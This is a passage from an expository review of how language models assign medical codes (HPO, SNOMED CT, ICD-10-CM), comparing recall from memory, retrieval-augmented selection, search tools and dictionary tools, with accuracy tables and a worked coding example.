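The wrong answers also varied with exposure. When GPT-4 gave a wrong Gene Ontology code, its label tended to share more words with the right label if the concept was common on the web. The codes that Pythia, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 repeated most often tended to belong to very common concepts. When these three models cannot recall a code, they seem to give one that appeared often in their training data, but GPT-4 did not have this bias.

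Annotation counts and PubMed Central hits are cruder measures. In the samples of Pericharla and colleagues, the correlation between them was 0.71 for the Gene Ontology, 0.49 for HPO and only 0.16 for HGNC numbers. In the latent-knowledge study, however, HPO codes with more annotations or more hits were quicker to learn, while the frequency of the term's name made no significant difference.

The number of hits for a code can't explain every result either. HPO codes and HGNC numbers both averaged 1.0 hits in the samples, but training added 20.7 points for HPO and only 1.2 for HGNC. A few frequently printed HGNC numbers may have raised the HGNC average, or the numbers themselves may be harder to learn.

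The premise about unused terms has the least direct support. The models' 0.3% accuracy on unused HPO terms is consistent with it, but that is the result the argument is meant to explain. HPO's files contain the codes of unused terms, so these codes probably appeared a few times in some models' training data. Pericharla and colleagues and the latent-knowledge study both left unused terms out of their training experiments. Hier, Platt and Nguyen included them in training, but their 799 test terms came from patient notes and were more common than HPO terms in general. It is therefore unknown how much training a model would need to learn the code of an unused term.

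### Codes that begin with 000

Hier and colleagues found that the 000 prefix helped both of their models recall HPO codes, even after the regression controlled for annotation count and PubMed Central hits. They had not expected the prefix to matter.

The researchers suggest that this "leading zero effect" comes from the way models split numbers into tokens. About a third of all HPO codes begin with 000, so models get a lot of training in producing that token after "HP:" and then have only four digits left to recall. This can help only if the model remembers something about those digits, because a random pick from the 6,500 or so codes in this block would almost never be right.

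The age of a term could instead explain the apparent effect of the three leading zeros. If HPO's editors assigned low numbers first, codes that begin with 000 belong to older terms, which have had more years to appear in papers, databases and web pages. The regression controls for hits in PubMed Central but not for exposure elsewhere on the web, so the zeros could reflect that extra exposure and have no effect of their own.

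Both explanations have trouble accounting for the Gene Ontology, where the prefix made almost no difference. Its codes also have seven digits, which a model would split in the same way, and its lower-numbered codes may also be older. But only 15.9% of the cellular-component codes begin with 000, so a model would be less likely to start with that token. These codes also average 9.9 hits in PubMed Central, compared with 1.1 for HPO codes, so the hit counts may already account for most of the effect of a term's age.

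The existing data do not settle the matter. Researchers could help settle it by comparing HPO terms that the editors added in the same year under different prefixes, or by testing a model that splits numbers into single digits. Until then, findings about partly remembered codes also need some caution, because a model that starts every code with 000 will get the first of the three groups of digits right for a third of HPO terms, even if it has learned nothing about those terms.

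### Common concepts with non-existent codes

Born and colleagues' SNOMED CT study seems to contradict the exposure argument. They used their company's software to count how often each concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries. They then compared these counts with how often the models gave a non-existent code for the concept when its mentions were already marked. The correlation was −0.04. Rarer concepts led to more non-existent codes, but frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of a mention's wording made no significant difference.

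This is weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears, because the study counted how often a concept occurs in hospital notes, whereas the argument concerns how often its code appears beside its name. That difference would explain why abbreviations for blood values, which doctors write constantly but without SNOMED CT codes, led to so many non-existent codes. Do and colleagues had likewise found that the frequency of an HPO term's name hardly predicts whether GPT-4 gives the correct code.

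The test notes also contained only 3,845 different concepts, about 1% of SNOMED CT. Each had come up in the care of at least one patient, so the test excluded concepts that nobody uses, which are the ones models remember worst in HPO. The correlation seems to be based on raw counts, so a few extremely common concepts may have dominated it.

Finally, a model that has forgotten a code may give a real code for something else, and this analysis did not count such errors. That cannot explain the whole result, because only wrong answers can be non-existent codes. When GPT-5.2 missed the reference code, about a fifth of its answers were non-existent codes. If that share were the same for all concepts, a drop in accuracy from 80% for common concepts to 20% for rare ones would raise the rate of non-existent codes from 4% to 16%. The near-zero correlation suggests that accuracy falls much less steeply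 than this as concepts become rarer in hospital notes, or that rare concepts lead to a different mix of errors.

The study does not refute the exposure argument, but hospitals cannot infer from that argument that a model will give real codes for the conditions and tests their doctors mention every day. To test the argument on SNOMED CT, researchers would need to count how often each name and code appear together on the web and compare that with the share of correct answers.

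Born and colleagues also found that models produced slightly more non-existent codes for concepts deeper in the hierarchy, which are more specific. The correlation averaged 0.09 across the models and was highest, at 0.12, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that general codes are more common in training text, which would fit the exposure argument. But depth accounts for less than 1% of the variation on average, and it also predicted recall only weakly in HPO and the Gene Ontology.

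### Printing codes beside terms

Hier and colleagues propose that medical authors routinely print the code next to each term. They think this may do more in the long run than other remedies. As an example, they cite a case report that lists HPO codes beside the clinical features of a patient with a variant in the gene TRPM3. Authors rarely print HPO codes, so there is room for improvement. The training experiments also support the idea that a model recalls a code better after seeing it more often beside its term.

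However, most of the added mentions would go to terms that are already common. Authors would print the codes of the features they write about, so "Seizure" would gain thousands of mentions and a rare malformation perhaps two. Many unused terms would gain none, because no published disease description uses them. Codes for moderately common features would probably benefit most, as some authors already discuss them.

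Nobody knows how many printed mentions of a code a model would need to remember it. In an experiment by Pericharla and colleagues, 100 presentations were too few for 79% of the HPO codes, although a large model may learn more efficiently during its original training. Any gain from printing more codes would come only after enough new papers had appeared and models had been trained on them. Authors who asked a language model for the codes could make matters worse by publishing wrong pairs of terms and codes.

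Printing codes would still be useful for other reasons. A code identifies exactly which concept the author meant, and it helps HPO's curators find evidence for new annotations, which could bring some unused terms into use. But printing codes is a slow and indirect way to make models give the right code, since software can already look up the number in the vocabulary.

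## Letting the model look codes up

With retrieval, a model picks from terms that software has fetched from the vocabulary. The model no longer has to recall an identifier such as HP:0001251, but the system still has to match the note's wording to the right term.

### Fetching candidates and choosing one

Most retrieval systems for medical codes follow roughly the same steps.

1. The developers turn every name in the vocabulary into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text, and store it with the term's code.
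2. When a phrase arrives, the program turns it into an embedding in the same way.
3. The program compares the phrase with all the stored names by cosine similarity and fetches the closest terms, often 20.
4. The model reads the phrase and the candidates and chooses one.
5. The program returns the code of the chosen term.

Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, give the example of "pale fundi" (the fundus is the back of the eye). The closest HPO term was "Pale eyelashes", with a similarity of 0.92, and "Depigmented fundus" scored 0.91. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given both among its 20 candidates and chose "Depigmented fundus", whereas a program that took the closest term would have chosen "Pale eyelashes".

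A system of this kind can fail in the search or in the choice, so its accuracy is a product:

P(right code) = P(target among the candidates) × P(target chosen, given that it is among them)

If the search finds the right term for 90% of phrases, and the model then picks it 95% of the time, the system is right for 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of phrases. A perfect model would raise this only to 90%. Fetching more candidates makes the search more likely to include the right term, but may make the model less likely to pick it because there are more wrong terms to choose from. When the system codes a whole note, the model must first detect each finding. If it detects 80% of them, the system correctly codes 0.80 × 0.855 = 68% of all findings.

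### Retrieval compared with memory

Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi took their test phrases from OMIM's descriptions of 236 inherited neurological diseases. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the signs and symptoms, and an expert discarded 203 phrases that were too vague or garbled to code, such as "legs and arms". Of the remaining 1,820 phrases, 438 matched an HPO name exactly. The embeddings came from BioBERT, an older and much smaller language model trained on biomedical text.

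| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from memory | 12% |
| Closest term, general-purpose spaCy embedding | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from memory | 51% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 62% |
| Doc2Hpo, a dictionary tool | 63% |
| Closest term, BioBERT embedding | 69% |
| GPT-4o with 20 candidates | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with 20 candidates | 88% |

GPT-4o was right for at least 80% of the phrases that were not exact matches, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for at least 84%. These minimums assume that both models got all 438 exact matches right. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 20 and then levelled off.

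GPT-4o scored 62% from memory, far above its 8.8% on the whole of HPO. The phrases describe features that doctors have published, and reviewers accepted any term they thought meant the same thing, provided its code was correct. When the models made a mistake from memory, they usually gave the right term, or nearly the right one, with the wrong code.

When given candidates to choose from, GPT-4o lost its lead over the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so recalling codes more accurately no longer helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored three points higher, but this lead is less certain because the reviewers considered its output when deciding whether two terms were equivalent, which may have favoured the terms it had chosen.

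*Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues, 2024) describes RAG-HPO, a program that applies retrieval to whole case reports. A language model first lists the phrases that describe the patient's health. The program codes exact matches directly. For the rest, it searches an index of more than 54,000 phrases, which combines HPO's names, synonyms and definitions with other wordings that the developers had checked. The model then chooses from 20 candidates, with the original sentence as context.

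The test used 112 published case reports, to which a genetic counsellor and a student with clinical training had assigned 1,792 HPO terms. With Llama 3 70B as the model, RAG-HPO had a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.80. On a subset of 77 cases, the same model without retrieval had an F1 of 0.12.

Of the 1,624 terms RAG-HPO assigned, 256 were false positives. Of these, 163 were relatives of the right term in the HPO hierarchy, 86 were unrelated and only 7 did not exist. In one near miss, the program coded "healed tongue lacerations" as glossitis, an inflammation of the tongue, although HPO has a term for cuts inside the mouth. Some of the unrelated terms arose because the instructions force the model to choose from the list, to keep it from inventing codes. When the search returns nothing suitable, the model has to pick something nonsensical. Letting it reject all the candidates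 would avoid this, but would leave some findings uncoded.

### Writing the name and looking up the code

A model can also name the term first, and the code can then be looked up in a dictionary. This method won the BioCreative VIII contest on HPO coding, which Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations*. The contest used 3,136 short observations from physical examinations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, such as "MOUTH: normal lips, tongue, high palate". Entrants had to return the HPO codes of the abnormal findings and ignore the normal ones.

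Five teams submitted results in September 2023. The winners, Soysal and Roberts, reached an F1 of 0.82, and the other teams scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The best existing tool, PhenoTagger, scored 0.63 without further training. The human annotators agreed with one another at an average F1 of 0.844, slightly above the winning score.

*PheNormGPT* (2024) explains how the winning system works. GPT-4 marks the finding in the text and writes the name of the matching HPO term. The developers asked for names because GPT models often gave wrong codes. The program first looks for the marked words in a dictionary of HPO names, synonyms and wordings from the training notes. If it finds no match, it looks up the name that GPT-4 wrote. For "flattened midface", GPT-4 might write "midface retrusion", and the dictionary supplies the code. Each request contains 25 worked examples, including 15 chosen for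 their similarity to the new observation.

This method still relies on the model's memory, but of names, which appear in print far more often than codes. It has trouble with very specific names. Weissenbacher and colleagues examined 105 of the system's errors and found that the most common was choosing a term that was too broad. For "hypoplastic 3rd toe digits", the system returned "Short toe" instead of "Short 3rd toe". The next most common errors involved descriptions that share few words with HPO's names, such as "wind swept hands" for fingers that bend towards the little-finger side.

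Another 32 of the 105 errors were mistakes or debatable choices by the annotators, so the system's real performance was probably somewhat better than its score. But the task was easier than ordinary coding, because the observations were short and each began with the part of the body concerned. The organisers saw performance drop notably in preliminary tests on general hospital notes.

### Giving the model a search tool

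In Larsen and colleagues' May 2026 study, the models could search HPO while reading a note. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3 30B reached the search tool through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting models to outside software. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an equivalent connection. The tool matched text rather than embeddings. It ranked exact matches first, then synonyms and partial matches, and returned the top 15 results.

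Two clinical geneticists wrote the four test notes, modelling them on real patients. The notes included traps such as a relative's condition in the family history or a list of symptoms that the patient did not have. Each of the five models read each note at least 50 times with the tool and 50 times without it, for a total of more than 2,000 runs.

| Model | F1 without search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|
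| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 0.59 | about 0.75 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.72 |

(The figures for Gemini are calculated from the averages, on the assumption that all five models count equally.)

Average precision rose from 56% to 90%. The rate of mapping errors (real features given a wrong or non-existent code) fell from 40.9% to 7.8%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 19.2% to 0.04%.

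A precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72 imply a recall of only about 0.60, so the models' errors with the search tool were mainly missed findings. They missed most findings that a note does not state outright, such as an abnormally small head that a model has to infer from a child's measurements. Average F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.34 for these inferred findings and from 0.50 to 0.76 for findings stated directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on inferred findings, with an F1 of 0.53. A search tool can do little to help with inferred findings, because the model has to notice that a measurement is abnormal before it has anything to search for.

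Searching HPO also cannot show whether a finding belongs to the patient or to a relative. Larsen and colleagues counted such mix-ups as hallucinations, along with invented findings and negated findings reported as present. Hallucinations were uncommon with or without the tool, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The same notes went through the phenotype tool in Epic, a widely used system for electronic health records. It was precise but missed many findings. It caught 2.4% of the inferred ones, while the best model with search caught 45%. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a cautious tool may suit a scan of a patient's entire record, and a more inclusive one a specialist consultation about a rare disease. (They describe Epic's tool as generative AI in one place and as rule-based in another, so the comparison does not show which technique is better.)

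The improvement with search was large and appeared in all five models. But there were only four notes, so a few unusual findings could noticeably shift the averages. The notes were also more detailed than many that doctors write outside genetics clinics.

### How much the model adds to the search

Song and colleagues published the largest recent comparison in September 2026. They merged seven existing test sets into a benchmark of 13,390 phrases and updated all the codes to the June 2026 HPO release. The phrases are already extracted, so the benchmark tests only the search for candidate codes and the choice among them.

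Their system, OntologyAligner, adds two steps to ordinary retrieval. Before the search, it adapts a general-purpose OpenAI embedding to HPO by training it to place names of the same concept closer together and similar names of different concepts further apart. After the model has ranked the 20 candidates, the system compares the model's top-ranked terms with the search's top result. If the model and the search disagree on the best term, and the terms are parent and child or siblings in HPO, the model ranks them again using the hierarchy.

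| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAG-HPO with its original embedding and gpt-5.6-sol | 79.7% |
| Closest term, OpenAI embedding, no language model | 80.8% |
| RAG-HPO with the OpenAI embedding and gpt-5.6-sol | 81.7% |
| Closest term, adjusted embedding, no language model | 82.6% |
| OntologyAligner without the adjusted embedding | 86.0% |
| OntologyAligner without the hierarchy check | 86.7% |
| OntologyAligner | 86.8% |

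Without a language model, the closest term was already correct for more than 80% of phrases. In the earlier test with BioBERT embeddings, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on the search by 19 points. Here gpt-5.6-sol improved on it by about four points, because the better embedding left fewer errors to correct. The hierarchy check added 0.1 points, or about 13 phrases.

RAG-HPO with the OpenAI embedding scored four points lower than OntologyAligner without the adjustment, although both used the same embedding and model and fetched 20 candidates. The instructions to the model and the information about each candidate must therefore matter. OntologyAligner gives the model each candidate's synonyms and definition.

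The choice of language model made little difference. On a sample of 2,100 phrases, accuracy ranged from 87.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 88.6% with Claude Opus 5. Replacing the OpenAI embedding with BioBERT's lowered accuracy by five points, even after the same adjustment to HPO.

A phrase's wording affected accuracy far more than any of these choices. Song and colleagues measured how many words each phrase shared with the closest HPO name for the right concept. Accuracy was 99.9% for exact matches, 84.1% for high overlap, 74.6% for low overlap and 58.1% for none. Accuracy did not fall steadily with depth in the hierarchy. It dipped to 84.6% for terms at levels seven and eight, but accuracy for deeper terms did not differ significantly from accuracy for those near the top.

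The overall score needs some caution because many phrases probably count twice. Two of the seven test sets are an older and a newer annotation of the same research abstracts, and together they supply 5,683 phrases, or 42% of the benchmark. OntologyAligner scored 80.9% on the older version and 85.7% on the newer one. The system was the same, so much of that difference must come from the annotations.

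### A test in which retrieval did worse than memory

Born and colleagues obtained a very different result with SNOMED CT. Retrieval almost eliminated non-existent codes. GPT-5.2 returned none, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned one each. Retired codes fell below 1% of distinct codes. But GPT-5.2's precision fell from 72% to 16%, and the other two models did little better.

The table compares retrieval with the task in which the models found the mentions themselves and coded them from memory. The last two columns are estimates. Multiplying recall by the 24,087 reference annotations gives the number of right codes, and dividing that by precision gives the number returned. These estimates assume that recall and precision were calculated over all mentions pooled together.

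| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Right codes | Codes returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Memory | 72.3% | 45.0% | 10,800 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Retrieval | 15.6% | 23.3% | 5,600 | 36,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Memory | 68.5% | 55.3% | 13,300 | 19,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieval | 20.4% | 25.5% | 6,100 | 30,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory | 72.2% | 31.8% | 7,700 | 10,600 |
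| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retrieval | 19.6% | 25.2% | 6,100 | 30,900 |

GPT-5.2 seems to have got about half as many codes right while returning more than twice as many in total. The paper indirectly supports the second estimate, because Claude Opus 4.6's single non-existent code made up 0.003% of its output, which also implies roughly 30,000 codes. The models probably returned more codes because the retrieval version first asked them only to list mentions, without having to code each one. If GPT-5.2 had returned 15,000 codes with the same 5,600 right, its precision would have been 37%. So the extra mentions can explain part of the drop, but the search for codes or the choice among them must also have gone badly wrong.

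Born and colleagues fetched only five candidates, using a general-purpose OpenAI embedding (the small version according to the methods section, the large one according to an appendix). They kept to five because the notes were already long, and they state that they were not trying to optimise retrieval. On HPO, Song and colleagues found no significant difference between fetching 3, 5, 10 and 20 candidates. The small and large OpenAI embeddings also performed almost equally well there, at 87.1% and 87.7%. Both had been adjusted to HPO, but without the adjustment the large one scored less than a point lower. On HPO, then, neither the number of candidates nor the choice of embedding would produce anything like the drop that Born and colleagues saw.

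SNOMED CT is harder to search, though, because it has nearly 20 times as many concepts as HPO, and they often differ in a single detail. For example, "Creatinine measurement" and "Creatinine measurement, serum" are separate concepts, and a few such variants can fill a list of five candidates. The number of candidates may therefore matter much more for SNOMED CT than it did for HPO.

The index probably did more damage, because Born and colleagues stored only each concept's official full name, whereas Song and colleagues also stored the synonyms. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations. In one of the test notes, "K" stands for "Serum potassium measurement", and the embedding of a single letter gives the search almost nothing to match. The models could see the whole note when they chose from the list, but that did not help if the right concept was not on it. Song and colleagues' phrases describe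 features of patients, so few are likely to be laboratory shorthand.

The paper does not report how often the right concept was among the five candidates, so readers cannot separate the effects of the short list, the embedding and the missing synonyms. Repeating the test with synonyms in the index and 20 candidates would show how much of the loss came from the set-up.

Another of the paper's measures improved with retrieval. It measures the overlap between the characters that the model and the reference assign to each concept, averaged over concepts. This rose from 5.4% to 11.7% for GPT-5.2, and by similar or larger amounts for the Claude models. The average weights every concept equally, although the most common one occurs 786 times in the annotated notes and a typical one only two or three times. Retrieval may therefore have helped with many infrequent concepts while failing on a few very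 frequent ones, such as blood tests. Born and colleagues do not discuss this possibility or break the retrieval results down by frequency.

Their test shows that a poor search can be worse than the model's memory, even when every code it returns is real. But retrieval does not always lower precision. In Larsen and colleagues' study, precision for HPO rose sharply with retrieval.

### Dictionary tools

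Older tools match the text directly against the vocabulary's names. *FastHPOCR* (Groza, Gration and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent tool that also does this but allows for some variation in wording. Groza and colleagues collected 573,507 words from medical sources and used GPT-4 to group words with the same meaning, such as "short", "shorter" and "shortening". They did this once, in advance, so the tool codes text without running a language model. It stores each HPO name as a set of these groups, ignoring word order and small words like "of", so "short phalanx of the thumb" and "shortening of the phalanx of the thumb" lead to the same term.

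FastHPOCR had an F1 of 0.76 on 228 research abstracts. The best competing tool, built on a neural language model, had 0.77 in its developers' own test. FastHPOCR processes 10,000 abstracts in about five seconds and indexes a new HPO release in about three minutes. This speed matters because HPO gained 1,303 terms between December 2022 and February 2024, so old documents may contain features that had no term when they were first coded. Developers can also update a retrieval index without retraining the language model, but reprocessing a large archive takes far more computing with a language model than with FastHPOCR.

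Groza and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the release. When they replaced retired codes in the test set with their current equivalents, FastHPOCR's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.76 without any change to the tool.

Dictionary tools do worse when doctors describe a feature in words that HPO does not use. A strict dictionary would have missed 686 of the 1,258 abnormal findings (55%) in the BioCreative test set because they matched no HPO name or synonym exactly. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* describes another tool, Fenominal, which HPO's developers designed to handle typing errors, but correcting the spelling does not help with a paraphrase. On Song and colleagues' benchmark, FastHPOCR with an up-to-date index scored lower than both versions of RAG-HPO.

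Tools also make errors when they miss a term's context. Garcia and colleagues found that FastHPOCR and Doc2Hpo reported "Pain" and "Anhidrosis" (an inability to sweat) in a patient whose disease is called "congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis". FastHPOCR's precision on their case reports was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for RAG-HPO, but they counted a term as wrong if it was broader than the reference term. For "swollen left arm", for example, FastHPOCR gave only the general term for swelling.

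When a dictionary tool finds no match, however, it returns nothing, and a person can fill that visible gap more easily than find a wrong code among right ones. In Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi's test, Doc2Hpo and GPT-4o working from memory had almost the same accuracy, but 99% of the codes that Doc2Hpo returned were right, compared with 65% of GPT-4o's.

Dictionary-based systems can also be trained on annotated notes. Born and colleagues retrained one such system, KIRI, which had won an earlier SNOMED CT contest, on their 204 training summaries. KIRI reached 77% precision and 78% recall, well ahead of the language models with or without retrieval. The comparison favours KIRI somewhat, because it was trained on 54,874 annotations in the style of the reference and the language models were given none.

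### Rare terms when lookup is allowed

Retrieval removes the main reason models fail on rare terms. The index lists an unused HPO term with its code, just as it does "Seizure", and the search doesn't depend on how often the code has appeared in print. If a note uses the term's official name, even a simple dictionary will find it. Song and colleagues achieved 99.9% accuracy on exact matches, so rarity can have little effect on such phrases.

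Rarity could still matter in three ways, and the studies here offer only indirect evidence on each.

The first is that rare terms may have few synonyms. HPO has an average of 2.3 names per concept, but the names are unlikely to be spread evenly. Features that doctors often discuss are more likely to acquire alternative names, and a term with only one name is harder to find from a paraphrase. The 58% accuracy for phrases that share no words with HPO's names shows how low accuracy could fall in such cases. Developers could add their own wordings, as Garcia and colleagues did for RAG-HPO. *PhenoRAG* instead retrieves from a synthetic database, and such artificial wordings could help most with terms that rarely appear in real texts. However, none of these papers compares accuracy for terms with many and few synonyms.

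Rare terms are also often very similar to other terms. HPO's dozens of terms for fused fingers and toes differ only in which digits are involved and how. The search may return several of them, and the model then has to choose between them on a single detail. RAG-HPO and the BioCreative winner both made many of their errors by choosing a term related to the right one. Sometimes the vocabulary itself makes the right choice unclear. HPO lists "excess neck skin" as a synonym of "Redundant neck skin" and "excess nuchal skin" as a synonym of "Thickened nuchal skin fold", although "nuchal" refers to the back of the neck. The contest's annotators had coded "excess nuchal skin" under both terms. Song and colleagues' results by depth suggest that specific terms are not always harder, but a term's depth in the hierarchy is not a reliable guide to how rare it is.

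Finally, systems that learn from annotated notes have few or no examples of rare terms. In the BioCreative test set, 135 of the 498 HPO terms (27%) did not occur in the training or validation notes. They accounted for only 148 of the 1,258 findings, so a system that missed every one of them could have had a recall of 0.88, higher than the winner's 0.80. The contest's scores are therefore almost no guide to performance on unseen terms. About 1,120 of the 3,845 concepts in KIRI's test were also absent from the training notes, and the paper gives no separate score for them.

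Some developers remove rare terms. The BioCreative winner left 5,219 HPO concepts out of its dictionary, mostly on the organisers' advice, because nobody expected them in a physical examination. This reduces false positives in the contest, but in a clinic the system could not code those features however clearly a doctor described them.

None of these retrieval studies reports accuracy by annotation count. Born and colleagues compared concept frequency with non-existent codes, but only for models working from memory. Researchers could easily sort the 13,390 phrases in Song and colleagues' public benchmark by how many diseases HPO links to the right term, then compare accuracy between phrases with similar wording overlap. They would also need to report separately how often the search fetched the right term and how often the model then chose it, because adding synonyms can improve only the search.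 Testing unused terms would also require newly written phrases, since notes and case reports are unlikely to contain enough examples of these terms.

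## Assigning ICD codes to whole patient records

Coding a whole record adds several steps to normalisation. The coder has to decide which conditions count for the visit, follow the rules for combining codes, and put the codes in order. The coder also does not know in advance how many codes the record needs, and ICD-10-CM has more than 70,000 to choose from.

*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional coders look up codes. A coder starts with ICD's alphabetical index, which lists medical terms and the codes they may lead to. Under "sepsis", for example, the index leads to A22.7 if the cause is anthrax and to T81.44 if the sepsis followed a procedure. The index often doesn't give the most specific code, so the coder finishes the search in the tabular list, which gives the full hierarchy and instructions for each code. The official rules take up another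 115 pages. According to a 2021 study the paper cites, a professional takes about 30 minutes on average to code an inpatient case.

### A worked example

Here is an invented note from an emergency department:

> Man, 58. Slipped on wet kitchen floor in his own house, landed on left hand. X-ray: closed Colles' fracture, left. Possible scaphoid fracture, repeat X-ray in ten days. Type 2 diabetes. Chronic kidney disease stage 3a, so no ibuprofen. Pneumonia in 2019, recovered. Cast applied, sent home.

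(A Colles' fracture is a break of the forearm near the wrist, and the scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist itself.) A coder would turn the note into five codes, in this order:

| Finding | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Colles' fracture | S52.532A | It is the reason for the visit, so it comes first. The final A stands for active treatment of a closed fracture. |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.22 | This code means type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease. |
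| Kidney disease, stage 3a | N18.31 | It gives the stage and must follow E11.22. |
| Slipped | W01.0XXA | It records how the injury happened. |
| Kitchen of his house | Y92.010 | It records where the injury happened. |
| Possible scaphoid fracture | none | Coders ignore suspected conditions in outpatients. |
| Pneumonia in 2019 | none | It is over and did not affect this visit. |

Suppose a model returns S52.532D, S62.002A, E11.9, N18.31 and W01.0XXA. The first code is wrong only in its last character, which should be A. D means the visit was a follow-up for a fracture that is healing normally.

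E11.9 is wrong because it breaks a coding rule. The code means type 2 diabetes without complications, which is a fair match for the words "Type 2 diabetes", and N18.31 is a perfect match for the kidney disease. But ICD-10-CM links diabetes and chronic kidney disease with the word "with", so the coder has to treat them as related here. A program that normalises one phrase at a time will not apply this rule.

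S62.002A, a fracture of the left scaphoid, breaks the rule against coding suspected conditions in outpatients. If the hospital had admitted the man and the fracture had still been "possible" when he left, the coder would have included it. The model also omitted the code for the kitchen as the place of injury.

Two of the model's five codes are right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.40. All five are real, current codes, so they would pass any check against the official list.

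### Asking for the code of an official description

A widely cited early test, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), involved none of these decisions. The researchers gave each model the official description of a code and asked for the code. They tested 27,320 codes that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had used within a year. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the American codes for procedures. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right code.

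| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT | ICD-10-CM, sample weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 13.0% |

Newer versions did better. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 27.5% on ICD-10-CM, and the June version scored 28.4%. GPT-4's score of 33.9% is close to the 37.5% that Bombieri and colleagues found for shorter ICD-10 codes.

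The last column shows results for 200 codes that the researchers drew at random, favouring those the hospitals used more often. The median code in this sample had 1,735 uses, compared with nine in the full ICD-10-CM list. GPT-4's score more than doubled, which again shows that accuracy per mention can far exceed accuracy per term.

Every model did better on frequent codes in all three code systems. Frequency was the best predictor of an exact match for ICD-9-CM and CPT, but code length was a better predictor for ICD-10-CM. A longer code has more characters to get wrong. It also tends to stand for a narrower condition, so longer codes are probably used less often.

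In 86.5% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, at least three characters in a row were correct, so it often found the right category but got the details wrong. Of all the wrong codes, 18.5% did not exist and 12.7% were real but too general for billing, and these groups overlap with the partly correct codes. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives an ICD-9-CM example in which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate" instead of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction". When the researchers also accepted codes with an equivalent meaning, GPT-4's score on the weighted ICD-10-CM sample rose only from 75.5% to 78.0%.

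*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on parts of 300 hospital discharge summaries, without the diagnosis. The models identified the condition far more often than the correct code. OpenAI's o3, which did best, named the main diagnosis for 90% of the patients but gave a correct ICD-9 code for only 45.3%. The 90% may be too high, because the researchers accepted any diagnosis that a smaller language model scored as similar enough to the doctor's wording. They did not report results for rare codes.

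### Giving the model the code book

One objection to Soroush and colleagues' test is that it measures recall, whereas coders look codes up. Kwan (2024) made this argument in *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*, using a small experiment on 100 ICD-10-CM descriptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6% of the codes right from memory. When a search program first fetched the 15 closest codes for each description and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose among them, it got all 100 right.

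According to Kwan's methods section, a match needed only the "main part" of the code to be right, which could have inflated the score. But in the published examples, S62.002A is marked wrong where the answer was S62.036A, so Kwan seems to have required the full code. The bigger problem is that the phrases read like the official descriptions in the search index, so a plain text search might have done nearly as well. One was "Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela", which no doctor would write in a note. Kwan therefore showed that a lookup solves the task Soroush and colleagues had set, but not that models can code records. Kwan reports no separate result for rare codes.

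Other researchers have confirmed the narrower point with more models. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on choosing codes from search results in a primary care classification. Twenty-eight reached an F1 above 0.8, and most almost never returned an invalid code.

Motzfeldt and colleagues gave models the code book and set them to work on whole records. Their system, also called Code Like Humans, has four steps:

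1. Extract the passages that may justify a code.
2. Look up matching terms in the alphabetical index.
3. Check the candidate codes against the tabular list and the rules for that chapter.
4. Resolve conflicts between codes and put them in order.

They tested it on MDACE, a set of American hospital charts in which people linked each code to the passage that supports it. The table gives micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so a code that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a hundred times. PLM-ICD is a 2022 classifier that researchers still use as the standard baseline.

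| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | about 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| PLM-ICD | about 6,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Code Like Humans, Qwen3 235B | about 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
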